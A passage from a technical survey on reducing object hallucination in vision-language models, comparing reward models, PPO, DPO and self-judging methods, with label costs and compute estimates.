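
Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the policy, so the two may make the same mistakes even if the reward model uses the image. If the reward model also wrongly detects a banana in a picture of oranges, PPO has no signal to correct the error.

### How a policy becomes a reward model

At each token, a language model summarizes everything so far in a vector called the hidden state. Its output layer turns that vector into a score for every word or part of a word in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer copies the SFT policy and replaces the output layer with a linear layer that produces one number:

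$$r_\phi(m,x,y)=w\cdot h_T+b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed the image, the prompt and the whole response, and $w$ and $b$ are the new weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most common design. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, $w$ has 4,096 entries and replaces an output layer of about 131 million weights.

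The new weights start out random. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of text models, initializes them with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. This gives about 0.016 for the LLaVA model. The scores are therefore meaningless until the developer trains the network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss from Section 1. This training usually changes the copied layers too. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), also on text models, limits it to two epochs so that the reward model is less likely to learn brittle patterns.

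The reward model is trained only on its output at the last token, so its outputs at earlier tokens may not be meaningful. In one example from the 2024 study, the outputs at earlier tokens were almost all negative, some below −7, while the final one was 0.65. This supports Zheng and colleagues' doubt about starting a value model from a copy of the reward model.

Sun and colleagues started from the SFT model so that the reward model would have basic multimodal abilities. They had too few labels to train a reward model from scratch. Ten thousand comparisons with two possible outcomes carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, which isn't enough to teach a network to recognize a motorcycle and follow a dialogue. A copy of the SFT model can already do both, so it only has to learn from the labels which responses people prefer.

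### Why the copy might miss the policy's errors

Sun and colleagues blamed the same inheritance when their reward model missed hallucinations during PPO. The SFT model connected images and text imperfectly, and the reward model started with the same flaw. They also doubted that more preference labels would make the reward model much better at spotting errors. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The copy has the policy's image encoder, connector and language model, so it extracts the same information from an image.
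2. The policy hallucinates because that information is missing or wrong.
3. Training on preference pairs doesn't supply the missing information.
4. The reward model therefore can't score an invented object below a real one, and PPO can't remove the invention.

If all this were true, PPO would not help, but it would not necessarily do harm, because equal scores for a true and a false description leave the policy's odds between them unchanged. PPO does harm if the copy also shares the policy's learned associations and scores the banana version slightly higher because bananas often appear with oranges. In the previous section's example, where the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of the accurate description and the KL coefficient is 0.1, a score difference of only 0.2 lowers the odds to less than 3 to 1.

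### Asking a model about objects it invented

The easiest claim to test is that a policy hallucinates because it lacks the information. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, then asked it about each object it had invented. In their example, the model described a clock on the wall but correctly answered no when asked whether the image contained one.

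Deleting the invented objects that the model denied when asked directly cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 49.0 to 36.0 per cent. The share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent, which implies that the model denied about two in five of its inventions. The researchers think a direct question weakens the influence of the preceding text, which dominates when the model writes freely.

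They asked only about objects they already knew were invented, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) also asked about real objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, rejected between 44 and 62 per cent of the objects they had invented. They also gave a randomly chosen real object a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen invented one 90 to 95 per cent of the time. So for roughly half of the hallucinations, the policy had the information but did not use it when writing.

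That judgment is useful even without training. Wang and Lai interrupted LLaVA-1.5-7B whenever it mentioned a new object, asked it whether the object was there, and made it rewrite the text if the answer ranked among the least certain 20 per cent. On 500 COCO images, invented objects fell from 431 to 210, while correctly named objects fell only from 1,232 to 1,176.

The copy argument is stronger for the other half, where the model still answers yes and its probabilities overlap with those for real objects. Even then, the hidden states often contain a trace of the error. Wang and Lai trained a linear scorer on these hidden states without human labels, using signals such as how much the state at an object's name changes when a plain grey image replaces the original. The scorer placed 68 to 82 per cent of these confident hallucinations among the riskiest 35 per cent of mentions, compared with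 17 to 29 per cent of the real objects that the model affirmed.

A reward model is also a linear layer on hidden states, so it could in principle learn to detect the same trace. However, Wang and Lai's scorer reads the middle layers at the object's name, and they found the signal strongest in those layers. A reward model reads the last layer at the end of the response, so preference training would have to carry the signal there, and the model would have to combine perhaps ten claims into one score. The scorer's practical gain was also modest. At the same refusal rate, adding it to the direct question let through 22 fewer invented objects on COCO across four models and 8 fewer on AMBER, though the AMBER difference could be chance.

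Using the direct question as a reward also requires rescaling the answer probabilities. To refuse the same 35 per cent of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a probability threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. With raw probabilities, the newer model could give a real and an invented object almost the same reward. Wang and Lai used ranks instead, which don't depend on the scale.

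### Larger reward models and larger judges

If the copy's limited perception is the problem, a more capable reward model should reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of two sizes, without captions or hand-written reward terms:

| Reward model | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
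| 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |

The larger, 13B reward model improved general answers by 5.6 points but did not change either hallucination score. It also came from a different SFT model, so it wasn't a copy of the policy. It read images at 336 × 336 pixels instead of 256 × 256, and the value model was larger too. The 13B SFT model hallucinated less than the 7B one. All of these changes should have helped the reward model notice errors, but with 96 questions, the test could have missed a real improvement of 0.2 or 0.3.

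The labels are another possible explanation, since both reward models learned from the same 10,000 comparisons. A label on a whole response does not identify which claim is wrong, and some labels may themselves have been wrong. One worked example for crowdworkers, as printed in the paper, marks Response 1 as having fewer hallucinations, but its explanation says that Response 1 contains a hallucination and Response 2 is factual. A larger model would learn from such labels just as readily. The score rose to 2.1 only when the reward model also received captions and the hand-written terms, which fits the view that the missing information has to be supplied separately.

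Amirloo and colleagues varied the size of the judge in online DPO rather than the size of a trained reward model. The 7B judge was the model the policy started from. The table lists each judge's accuracy on held-out preference pairs and the policy's scores after training on POVID's prompts.

| Judge | POVID pairs (%) | RLHF-V pairs (%) | VLFeedback pairs (%) | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
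|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| 7B | 93.0 | 81.9 | 79.1 | 2.72 | 81.6 | 40.7 |
| 34B | 98.6 | 93.9 | 90.9 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 |

The larger judge made a third as many errors on RLHF-V pairs and fewer than half as many on VLFeedback pairs. The policy trained with it hallucinated less and lost less general ability than the one trained with the 7B judge. The gap of 0.22 on MMHal-Bench-V is within the noise of a 96-question test. The original MMHal-Bench shows a larger gap in the same direction (2.52 against 2.88), but it uses the same questions, so it adds little independent evidence.

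These results are consistent with the copy argument but don't establish it. The 34B judge was a different model from the policy and also larger. Neither study included a judge or reward model of the policy's size that started from unrelated weights, so neither can separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of being small.

### When a stronger teacher makes the policy guess

Chen and colleagues argue that a model more perceptive than the policy can be a bad source of training data. A strong model can describe details such as a computer mouse beside a laptop or a green glass object in a corner. Training on these descriptions teaches a weaker policy that can't detect such details to guess, as Sun and colleagues argued that training on human-written answers does.

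To test it, they had Qwen3-VL-8B describe images from LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the descriptions. They repeated this with between 2,500 and 10,000 examples. The policy's POPE score fell below its starting value of 85.9 every time, and it fell further with more data, although the teacher itself scored 88.9. They also compared three sources of training text on AMBER, with 10,000 examples each:

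| SFT on descriptions from | Invented objects (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 7.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, selected by their method | 4.5 | 15.4 |

Length probably explains much of the doubling in the last column, so the doubling is weaker evidence of guessing than it looks. In Wang and Lai's tests on AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 296 tokens per description and LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 97. The share of mentioned objects that were invented was nearly the same for both models (7.6 and 7.7 per cent), yet 60.1 per cent of Qwen's descriptions contained an error, against 36.0 per cent of LLaVA's. A student that copied its teacher's long style would probably reach about 60 per cent too. The rise in invented objects from 7.6 to 9.2 per cent is better evidence of guessing, but it is much smaller.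 Chen and colleagues do not report length or coverage for this comparison.

The experiment also concerns a stronger model that writes the training text, whereas a reward model only scores text that the policy wrote. Whether a scorer with better vision than the policy also encourages guessing depends on the training method. Suppose the policy can't read the title on a book cover and samples two guesses, one of them right by luck. In online DPO, a judge that can read the cover picks the lucky guess, and the loss raises its probability. Neither response admits ignorance, so the policy learns to keep guessing. A judge with the same vision as the policy couldn't tell which guess was right. In PPO, a reward model that scores a wrong title below an admission of ignorance would penalize most of the guesses, and better vision would help it identify the wrong ones.

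### The policy as its own judge

OSCAR, Chen and colleagues' training method, relies on the policy to check its own claims. The policy writes a description one sentence at a time, sampling several candidates at each step, and uses tree search to explore how the description could continue from each one. Each sentence's reward is the probability that the policy answers no when asked whether the sentence mentions absent objects. A finished description also gets a quality score between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the description names any object missing from COCO's labels. The best and worst branches become preference pairs for DPO, and the updated policy generates new pairs for the next round.

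Over three rounds, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 49.0 to 27.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.8 to 5.4 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. On AMBER, the smaller model's hallucination rate fell from 31.2 to 17.2 per cent, but its coverage also fell, from 49.6 to 45.7 per cent. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 72.2 to 75.8 per cent, so the judge seems to have improved along with the policy instead of drifting.

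Despite the method's name, the policy's own judgment did not produce most of this. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model after one round with different parts of the reward:

| Reward used to choose the pairs | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.0 |
| Policy's own check of each sentence, without tree search | 46.7 |
| Policy's own check, with tree search | 45.6 |
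| Quality score gated by COCO labels, with tree search | 44.0 |
| Both rewards, with tree search | 32.0 |

The policy's own check lowered the rate by at most 3.4 points, and the label-gated score lowered it by 5, but together they lowered it by 17. One plausible reason is that the labels reject errors the policy can't recognize, while its own check identifies which sentence went wrong. That would fit Wang and Lai's finding that a model recognizes only about half of its hallucinations. These results call for some caution because Object HalBench also uses COCO's labels. A separate baseline in the paper, described as using the same hallucination check with beam search (which keeps only the likeliest partial responses at each step), reached 38.4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.7 or 45.6 per cent in the ablation.

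### DPO has no separate reward model

DPO is the limiting case of sharing weights between the reward model and the policy. It computes its implied reward, derived in Section 1, from the policy's own probabilities, so the reward and the policy change together during training. Because DPO has no separate reward model, a developer who worries about shared errors can't swap in a larger one.

The shared weights matter less in DPO than in PPO, where the reward model must score new, unlabelled responses. DPO applies its implied reward only to pairs in which, for example, an annotator, an object detector or a stronger model has already marked the better response. If an annotator rejected the description with the banana, the loss lowers its probability relative to the accurate one, whether or not the policy can detect that there is no banana.

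The policy's perception also affects how well it describes new photographs. If its hidden states distinguish bowls with bananas from bowls without them, it can learn to mention bananas only when they are there. Otherwise, it can only mention them less often in all its descriptions, which lowers both hallucination and coverage. PPO with a perfect reward model would face the same limit, because the policy still has to write the description from what its own encoder and connector supply.

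## What each method costs in labels and in GPU-hours

Developers have to pay for both labels and computing time. Most papers report the number of labels but not their price, and few report how long training took.

### What counts as a label

Preference labels differ widely in price and in how much information they give the model. In a human comparison, a crowdworker reads two responses and picks one. Each comparison cost about 30 cents for LLaVA-RLHF. A human correction takes longer, because the annotator has to find each error and write a replacement. RLHF-V used about 1,400 corrections, which would have cost less in total than LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons if each correction cost less than about $2.10.

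A correction by GPT-4V is much cheaper. Yang and colleagues had it describe the image, then copy each sentence of the response, score it, name the type of error, rewrite it and give a reason. In their printed example, the response has 74 words and GPT-4V's feedback has roughly 400. Including the image and the long instructions, one correction takes perhaps 2,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, it would cost about 4 cents, and all 4,800 corrections would cost about $190. The corrections are not always right, and Yang and colleagues point out hallucinations in GPT-4V's feedback in the same example.

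GPT-4V can also insert errors into a good answer, as it did for POVID. These labels are weaker because they don't capture the mistakes the policy itself makes. VLFeedback instead ranks four graded responses for each of its 80,000 examples, which can form up to six pairs per example. Ranking responses automatically with an open model or an object detector takes only computing time.

Descriptions written by GPT-4V are less useful as labels. In the RLHF-V paper, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5 to 75.3 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,200 of them.

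A "sample" may also contain more than one label. Yang and colleagues took their 4,800 prompts from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its preferred responses as reference answers. Each OPA-DPO sample therefore contains a GPT-4V correction and the response that RLAIF-V had already ranked as preferred. The loss compares both with the model's original response, so 4,800 samples give 9,600 text pairs.

### Hallucination removed per thousand labels

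Yang and colleagues retested the released models on AMBER under the same conditions, with each model always generating its most probable next token. For methods without a released model, they copied scores from other papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B started with a hallucination rate (Hal) of 34.7 per cent.

| Method | Labels | Kind of label | Hal after training (%) | Points removed per 1,000 labels | Source of the score |
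|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | GPT-4V corrections | 11.6 | 4.8 | their own model |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | rankings by LLaVA-NeXT | 16.2 | 1.2 | retest |
| mDPO | 10,000 | GPT-4V rankings | 24.5 | 1.0 | copied from the mDPO paper |
| HALVA | 21,500 | inserted errors | 32.2 | 0.1 | copied from the HALVA paper |
| POVID | 17,000 | inserted errors | 34.3 | 0.02 | retest |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | GPT-4 corrections | 35.6 | −0.15 | retest |

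The changes in the last two rows are indistinguishable from no effect. Both are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.5 points for a rate near 35 per cent on AMBER's 1,004 images. The copied mDPO score is a fair comparison, because the mDPO experiments also started from 34.7. The comparison with HALVA is less certain, because published scores for the untrained model range from 34.7 to 36.4 and HALVA's gain is 2.5 points.

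OPA-DPO's lead is partly due to its small training set. Yang and colleagues also trained on half the data, which lowered Hal to 15.1. The first 2,400 samples removed 19.6 points, or 8.2 per 1,000, while the next 2,400 removed 3.5, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is close to RLAIF-V's average over 16,000 pairs. They also found that 600 samples were enough to beat most of the other methods on measures of hallucination. A method tested with few labels will look efficient per label because the first labels reduce hallucination the most.

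OPA-DPO's advantage per label also depends on the benchmark. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 61 to 45 per cent with OPA-DPO and to 38 per cent with RLAIF-V. That is a drop of 3.3 points per 1,000 labels for OPA-DPO and 1.4 for RLAIF-V, a ratio of a little over two instead of about four.

The loss function matters as much as the labels. On mDPO's own pairs, plain DPO removed only 0.02 points per 1,000 labels. DPO on all 80,000 examples in the larger VLFeedback dataset lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's Hal only from 31.0 to 29.0, or 0.025 points per 1,000 examples.

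A method that needs more labels for the same improvement can still be cheaper if its labels are automatic. CHAIR-DPO reduced hallucination by about 20 points with 70,000 pairs, only 0.3 points per 1,000, but an object detector ranked all of them. At 30 cents per comparison, crowdworkers would have cost $21,000 for that many pairs and $4,800 for RLAIF-V's 16,000 rankings. With automatic labels, the number of labels mostly affects computing time, and the quality of the detector or judge matters more.

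### The PPO model in the retest

The retest includes one model trained with PPO, LLaVA-RLHF. Its 7-billion-parameter version has a Hal of 46.6, which is 11.9 points worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model listed as its starting point. The table lists LLaVA-RLHF's data size as 122,000, so PPO seems to have used the most labels and made hallucination worse.

The retest can't show what PPO did to the AMBER score because it doesn't include LLaVA-RLHF's starting model. Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF from their own fine-tuned model, not from LLaVA-1.5. Their model was trained on about 220,000 supervised examples and took images at 256 × 256 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on 665,000 supervised examples, plus 558,000 image-text pairs for pre-training, and takes images at 336 × 336.

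The two papers do share one test, POPE's hardest yes/no questions, and Sun and colleagues report accuracy before and after PPO:

| Model | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, measured by Yang and colleagues | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF before PPO, measured by Sun and colleagues | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF after PPO, measured by Sun and colleagues | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF after PPO, measured by Yang and colleagues | 80.0 | 82.5 |

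The two measurements of the finished model agree to within a point. LLaVA-RLHF was already 3 to 5 points behind LLaVA-1.5 before PPO began, and PPO barely changed the gap. Some of the gap on AMBER probably also existed before PPO, though POPE doesn't test long descriptions, where PPO could have done more harm.

The 122,000 figure is the number of human-labelled examples used in supervised fine-tuning. PPO's preference labels were the 10,000 comparisons, and its 72,000 prompts needed no preference labels. The table also lists LLaVA-RLHF's feedback as "Self-Reward", although crowdworkers supplied the comparisons.

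Measured from the correct starting model, PPO raised the average MMHal-Bench score from 1.76 to 2.05, or 0.03 points per 1,000 labels if the label count is 10,000. OPA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2.01 to 2.83, or 0.17 points per 1,000 labels. This comparison is still rough, because Yang and colleagues scored the released LLaVA-RLHF model at 1.88, which is 0.17 below the original 2.05, and that difference is more than half of PPO's apparent gain.

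The 10,000 comparisons did improve general helpfulness. On LLaVA-Bench, which rates it, LLaVA-RLHF scored 88.9 in the retest, compared with 83.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 81.4 and 84.3 for the DPO models. Crowdworkers used helpfulness to break ties, so a measure that counts only hallucination undervalues their labels.

### Labels for a reward model

Label counts are easier to compare in the Apple study, because Amirloo and colleagues used the same starting model throughout. Their PPO run used a reward model trained on VLFeedback's 80,000 examples, while their DPO run used POVID's 17,000 pairs. The two runs scored almost the same on hallucination, although PPO used nearly five times as many labels.

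PPO may need fewer than 80,000 labels. LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run was stable with only 10,000 comparisons, and Amirloo and colleagues did not try training a reward model on a smaller part of VLFeedback.

A reward model also lets PPO reuse labels, because a model trained on 10,000 comparisons can score any number of new responses. LLaVA-RLHF went through its 72,000 prompts four times, so its reward model scored 288,000 responses, or about 29 for every human comparison. In DPO, each label applies to only one pair. Adding a prompt to a PPO run therefore requires no new labels, while adding one to a DPO dataset requires at least one. This reuse is useful when people write the labels and the reward model is accurate. If the reward model misses hallucinations, as it did here, reusing it repeats those mistakes.

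Cheap labels further weaken the case for a reward model. In the Apple study, chosen responses from a weaker model worked about as well as GPT-4V's. A developer still has to pick reasonable responses, and Amirloo and colleagues suggest using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to do so. A language model can then create the rejected responses by inserting an error into each good one.

### Counting the computation

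Few papers give running times, so the best way to compare the algorithms is to count the arithmetic. The unit here is a token pass, which is one token going forward through a 7-billion-parameter network. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as much computation. Computation grows in proportion to network size, so running one token forward through a 13-billion-parameter model counts as 1.9 token passes.

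LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 image into 14 × 14-pixel squares, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. With a 100-token answer, each sequence has 676 tokens, ignoring the prompt text, which is usually short. The image makes up 85 per cent of the sequence, so halving the length of the answer would reduce compute by only about 7 per cent.

DPO trains on a stored pair of sequences totaling 1,352 tokens. The reference policy needs one forward pass, and the policy being trained needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take three times as much compute. The total is 1,352 + 4,056 = 5,408 token passes. If the developer stores the reference probabilities, each later pass over the data takes only 4,056.

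Online DPO must first generate each preference pair. The policy reads the image once and writes two answers, which takes 576 + 200 = 776 token passes. A judge then reads the image and both answers. With a 34-billion-parameter judge, like the one Amirloo and colleagues used, this adds the equivalent of another 3,769 policy token passes. The responses are new each time, so the developer can't store the reference probabilities in advance.

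PPO trains on single responses. The policy generates each response, and the reference policy, reward model and value model each process it once. The update then requires forward and backward passes through both the policy and the value model. If all the networks have 7 billion parameters and the update goes over each batch once, one response takes 6,760 token passes. LLaVA-RLHF's reward and value models had 13 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues describe two epochs of gradient steps per batch, which brings the total to about 15,500.

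The table also includes OViP, the online method of Liu and colleagues. The count assumes that its 7-billion-parameter scorer reads each of the 16 answers to a prompt beside a reference answer of the same length. OViP then trains on four sequences: the chosen answer with the real image, the rejected answer with the real image, the chosen answer with a generated image, and the chosen answer with no image.

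| Method | Sampling | Scoring or judging | Reference policy | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 0 | 0 | 1,352 | 4,056 | 5,408 |
| Online DPO with a 34B judge, one pair | 776 | 3,769 | 1,352 | 4,056 | 9,953 |
| PPO, all models 7B, one response | 676 | 1,352 | 676 | 4,056 | 6,760 |
| PPO with LLaVA-RLHF's settings, one response | 676 | 2,511 | 676 | 11,589 | 15,452 |
| OViP, one prompt | 2,176 | 3,200 | 2,128 | 6,384 | 13,888 |

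For PPO, the scoring column includes the value model's first pass over each response. OViP's total leaves out the image generator and the language model that writes the generator's instructions, because an image generator's compute can't be measured in token passes.

PPO takes only 25 per cent more compute per example than DPO when its models are small. Much of PPO's compute goes to the value model, which has to train alongside the policy. In LLaVA-RLHF, training the value model took 7,533 of the 15,452 token passes, nearly twice as many as training the policy.

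### Why running times differ from the count

These figures count arithmetic operations, which GPUs can perform much faster in training than in sampling. During training, a GPU can process all 676 tokens of a sequence at once. During sampling, it must finish each token before starting the next, so much of its capacity sits idle unless it generates many responses in parallel. In RLHF for text models, sampling often takes over 90 per cent of the running time.

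That share would probably be lower for image descriptions, because the 90 per cent figure comes from training in which responses can run to thousands of tokens. A 2,000-token answer takes 20 times as many generation steps as a 100-token one, but the full sequence grows only from 676 to 2,576 tokens, less than a fourfold increase. Generation therefore takes a larger share of the running time as answers get longer. Training a model to reason at length about an image would take much more GPU time for sampling than training it to write short captions.

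The count is also based on training every parameter. With LoRA, the backward pass takes less compute because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. This reduces the compute for training more than for sampling or judging, so it cuts DPO's GPU-hours by a larger proportion than PPO's.

### The cost of a whole run

The number of training examples affects total compute more than the compute per example does. LLaVA-RLHF trained on 288,000 sampled responses at 15,452 token passes each, or about 4.5 billion in total. Training its reward model added little, since one epoch on 10,000 pairs with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 75 million token passes.

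Yang and colleagues' OPA-DPO used far fewer examples, with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and four of DPO on 4,800 samples. Each DPO sample contains five sequences. Three pair the real image with the reference answer, the corrected answer and the model's own answer, and two pair a distorted image with the reference and corrected answers. Processing one sample takes about 13,500 token passes, 2.5 times as many as an ordinary DPO pair. The whole procedure takes about 300 million token passes, or one fifteenth of LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run.

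The two runs used almost the same compute per example, 15,500 against 13,500. Nearly all of the difference in total compute comes from PPO training on 15 times as many examples. Sun and colleagues did not test a shorter PPO run, so it is unclear whether the model needed that many.

In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the methods is smaller because PPO and DPO used the same 17,000 prompts. Their PPO run lasted three epochs. Suppose that DPO also ran for three epochs, the shortest length they tried, and that PPO updated once on each batch. DPO would then take about 0.23 billion token passes and PPO about 0.34 billion. The reward model needed 4,000 training steps with a batch size of 32, which is 128,000 pairs or another 0.52 billion. Training the reward model would therefore have cost more than the PPO run itself, and the two together cost nearly four times as much as DPO.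 (LLaVA-1.6 uses more than 576 tokens for most images, which raises all of these totals.)

### Models in memory

Memory can rule out a method even when a developer has enough labels and GPU-hours for it. In the usual 16-bit format, each billion parameters takes 2 gigabytes. The four models in LLaVA-RLHF's smaller version have 40 billion parameters in total. Stored separately, they would take 80 gigabytes, which is all the memory of the largest A100 GPU, leaving none for training. The four models in the version with a 13-billion-parameter policy would take 104 gigabytes.

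With LoRA, the policy and the reference policy can share one frozen network, with the added matrices switched on for one and off for the other. The reward and value models can share a second network in the same way. That would halve the weights to 40 gigabytes. The added matrices are small. At the rank of 64 that Sun and colleagues used, LoRA adds about 524,000 parameters to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, or 3 per cent of its 16.8 million. At the rank of 256 that Yang and colleagues used, it would add 12.5 per cent.

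DPO needs much less memory. A policy and a separate reference policy, each with 7 billion parameters, take 28 gigabytes, and LoRA or stored reference probabilities reduce this to 14. Online DPO loses that advantage if it uses a large judge. The 34-billion-parameter judge takes 68 gigabytes, so in practice it needs its own GPU or must run as a separate service.

### Judges and label generation

Offline methods seem to need few GPU-hours partly because papers often leave out the compute used to produce the data. A developer who makes a new dataset has to run a model to write the responses and a model to rank them before training starts.

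On the assumptions above, making the labels would account for nearly a third of the token passes in the second round of Yu and colleagues' iterative DPO method. Writing five responses to a prompt and classifying each one takes about 5,000 token passes. The method's filter then discards nearly half of the resulting pairs, so each usable pair takes about 10,000. Training on that pair for five epochs takes about 21,600 more.

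Yu and colleagues limited the computation needed for checking by having the classifier judge whole responses. If it had reread the image for each sentence, checking a five-sentence response would have taken about five times as much computation. RLAIF-V breaks the judging into smaller questions and adds up the scores, which gives more detailed feedback but takes more computation per label.

OViP makes new labels at every step, so it can't reuse one set over several epochs. Liu and colleagues trained on 8,730 samples. If the policy sampled 16 answers for each, one epoch would take about 140,000 answers, half as many as LLaVA-RLHF's entire PPO run. Not every prompt gives a usable pair, so the method stores pairs in a buffer and updates the policy whenever there are enough for a batch. As the policy hallucinates less, it produces fewer bad answers to learn from, so each usable pair probably takes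 more sampling.

Bias-driven hallucination sampling, the method from the Apple study, uses no judges. It splits each sentence of a good answer at a random point and has the policy finish the sentence with nearly all of the image hidden. The sentences don't depend on one another, so a GPU can generate them in parallel. A small text model checks whether the result differs enough from the original. If it doesn't, the policy tries again, up to five times in total.

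Training with the free labels on 5,000 prompts from POVID raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 86.3, and the share of labelled objects that descriptions mentioned from 68.1 to 75.6 per cent. DPO on the same prompts with GPT-4V's inserted errors reached 81.9 and 71.8. But the free labels did worse on hallucination, and matched GPT-4V's labels on MMHal-Bench-V only when the policy generated fresh samples during training, which again saves labels but takes more computation.

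### Published hardware and running times

Published figures are sparse:

| Run | Method | Hardware | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | PPO | eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each | about 500 PPO steps |
| Amirloo and colleagues, policy | PPO | one GPU | three epochs |
| Amirloo and colleagues, reward model | supervised training on pairs | eight GPUs | 4,000 steps |
| RLHF-V | dense DPO | eight A100 GPUs | less than one hour |

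Only the RLHF-V run has a reported training time. It used less than 8 GPU-hours, even though it trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. No group seems to have published GPU-hours for PPO and DPO on the same vision-language model. Comparing the RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF figures wouldn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two runs also differ in data, base model and length.

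The token counts allow a rough estimate of GPU-hours. One token pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations, and an A100 can probably sustain about 100 trillion per second in training, a third of its official maximum. At that rate, LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run would take about 170 GPU-hours, or just under a day on eight GPUs, and OPA-DPO's training would take about 12. The real PPO figure is likely to be higher because sampling is slower than this rate assumes, and the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

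Even so, the labels probably cost more than the computation in LLaVA-RLHF. At $2 per GPU-hour, the estimated PPO run costs about $350, while the comparisons cost $3,000. The PPO run would have had to last nearly eight days on eight GPUs to cost as much as the labels. For RLHF-V, the GPU bill at that price would be under $16, so the corrections cost more than the training if each cost more than about a cent. When people do the labelling, the best way to save money is to use fewer or more informative labels. GPU time becomes the main expense only when another model does the labelling.

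Tuning can also take more computation than the final run. In the Apple comparison, a DPO run took roughly a quarter of the arithmetic of PPO and its reward model, so four DPO runs would take about as much as PPO and its reward model. Running all 432 combinations of DPO settings that Amirloo and colleagues list would have taken more than 100 times as much computation as their PPO run and its reward model. PPO needs tuning too, but the reward model only has to be trained once. By the same count, each additional PPO setting takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an additional DPO setting, before allowing for slower sampling.
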